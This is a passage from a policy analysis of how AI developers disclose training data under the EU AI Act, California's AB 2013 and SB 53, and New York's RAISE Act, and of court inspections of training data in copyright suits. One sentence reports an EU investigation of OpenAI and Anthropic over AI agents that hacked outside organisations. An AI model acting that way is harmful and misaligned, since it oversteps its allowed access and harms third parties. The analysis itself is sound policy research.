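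The middle size band for text is so wide that it includes both Olmo 3, with about 6 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 1 billion. The 3% rule also allows large omissions. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 290 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 times as much text as Banaei and colleagues inserted in the OLMo experiment. The Commission does forbid developers to split a dataset to get its parts under the threshold.

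Another gap in the list of domains is that it covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a developer can name the archive without listing any of the websites in it. The owner of an unlisted website can ask a developer whether it used the site. The Commission recommends that developers answer, but they don't have to.

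The form also requires a general description of how the developer avoided or removed illegal content. It has no question about legal but dangerous material, such as virology papers. So even a truthful summary could not support a claim that a model was not trained on pathogen data.

### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). It can learn much more from the documents than from the public summary, because the Act requires most developers to keep records of where their data came from and how they selected it. The Commission can fine a developer for giving a misleading answer.

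However, the Commission plans to use these powers over the summaries sparingly. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office may verify whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it will not go through individual works or check whether the developer used specific content. A false summary could therefore pass if it is complete and consistent.

A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. Under the earlier deterrence condition, that fine outweighs any gain from a false summary below €1.5 billion if the chance of exposure is 50%, but only gains below about €79 million if the chance is 5%.

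The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office more to supervise. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office has exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over those inside very large online platforms and search engines. It will also receive reports of serious incidents from these companies. These changes concern AI products more than training data. During negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the amendment's proposed delay to rules on high-risk systems would not affect Articles 91 to 93. The article also cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

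The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't reply.

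The office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It has been more willing to investigate visible incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. A false statement about training data leaves no such victim to report it, so the whistleblower tool the office has launched may be its best chance of learning about one.

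### How complete the summaries are

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded the published summaries. The researchers searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as an official summary. One researcher scored each document on up to 242 points and a second checked the scores. The Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about data from the web stated only that Microsoft follows the relevant laws on personal information.

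These scores measure how much a developer discloses, not whether those disclosures are true. If a developer answers "no" to a question such as whether it used synthetic data, the follow-up questions do not count towards its score. This is fair to honest developers, but a dishonest one could falsely answer "no" without losing points.

By August, the large developers had begun to publish their summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group that created the scoring method, graded 38 of the 39 summaries it had found. The average was about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. Some answers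 were too vague to be false, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content.

In early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The lab had graded 64 of them. The best grades went mainly to small developers, many of them with open models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. Enforcement seems to have led more companies to fill in the form, but it has not yet made the largest ones answer in detail.

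### California and New York

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI available to people in the state. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes its requirement for a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not provide a way to check the answers. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of individual datasets.

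xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it violated free speech and property rights. In March 2026, a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. As Loring (2026) pointed out, this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. According to Lawfare, the appeal could affect other AI transparency laws, because the outcome can depend on how strictly the court thinks the Constitution requires it to examine compelled disclosure.

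SB 53 concerns procedure rather than data. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, but a statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption could matter a lot, since several companies graded their models' reasoning by accident and their employees could sincerely have denied doing so.

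The law does not require an independent audit. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, who may be the most likely source of evidence that a statement is false. The penalty is small for companies of this size. Even at a 50% chance of exposure, a $1 million fine outweighs only gains below $1 million, so most of the deterrence has to come from damage to the company's reputation.

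An early dispute showed that it can be hard to decide whether a developer broke its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. It also said the framework was ambiguously worded, though OpenAI had written it and so was responsible for the ambiguity.

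New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model but requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### Trade secrets, cost and the temptation to understate

Developers object to disclosure mainly because good training data gives them an advantage over competitors. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A competitor that learned which sources a developer had chosen could copy the selection without paying for the experiments behind it. The European Commission accepts part of this argument, so its form requires little information about private and licensed data.

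The second objection is cost. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised it in Techdirt against AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they used. No machine-readable list of such works exists to compare a dataset with, and owners of software can register it without making the code public. Mullin expects only the largest companies could afford to try to comply. The objection is strong against requiring a complete list of works, but not against requiring a list of crawled domains, which a developer's own software can produce.

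Supporters of disclosure reply that much of the data belongs to other people. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* criticises xAI for claiming trade-secret protection over personal data and copyrighted works obtained from others. The Knight Institute's appeals court brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large technology companies control what the public can find out about their systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

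Rights holders also need to know what a developer used before they can enforce their rights. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The opinion does not bind the court, but it shows how hard it is for a publisher to establish that its work was used when it has only a chatbot's answers and a vague public summary.

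A developer that names a disputed source may give its opponents evidence for a lawsuit, and writing "publicly available data" is less risky. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of the summaries mentioned any of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. This is what one would expect if developers disclosed as little as they could, though it does not prove that any of them lied. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

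The trade-secret argument is much weaker against a confidential inspection than against publication. US courts have already ordered or supervised such inspections.

### Inspections in copyright lawsuits

In a lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other, and the court can punish a party that withholds or destroys it. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on a procedure for inspecting its training data. OpenAI would make the data available in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. The authors' representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement, show identification and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but could not copy the data into them.

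*The New York Times* and other newspapers got a different kind of access in their lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines (isolated computers running on shared hardware), where the newspapers' experts searched the datasets with their own programs. In a letter to the court that November, the newspapers' lawyers said that they and the experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search since the beginning of the month.

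On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers wrote that without these, they could not use the recovered results to determine where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles to build its models. The experts had to repeat about a week of work. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested. The lawyers also argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data.

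The incident shows a practical weakness of inspecting data on the Prover's machines. A Verifier should keep its own programs and a protected record of its results, even if the data has to stay with the Prover. The newspapers' search for known articles was also much easier than a regulator's search for any dangerous biology text would be, because the newspapers could compare the datasets with their own archives.

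Evidence from inside a company can reveal far more than a summary does. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. Internal documents and testimony like those in the case can also show why a company chose a source and whether it knew about the legal problem, which an inspector could not learn from the final training data alone.

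But courts can examine only what a developer has kept. OpenAI deleted two collections of books in 2022, before the authors sued. In November 2025, a judge in New York ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion. Such messages can show why a company deleted a dataset, but they are no substitute for the data. If the law had required OpenAI to commit to its datasets before training, the authors could at least have tested whether a surviving copy was the one OpenAI had used.

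Court inspections are also slow and narrow. Someone has to sue, persuade the court to let the case continue, and pay for lawyers and experts. The search then covers that party's works, and confidentiality rules usually keep the details from the public. A judge can order a company to produce all its relevant datasets, but the other side still depends on the company's records and witnesses to tell whether any are missing.
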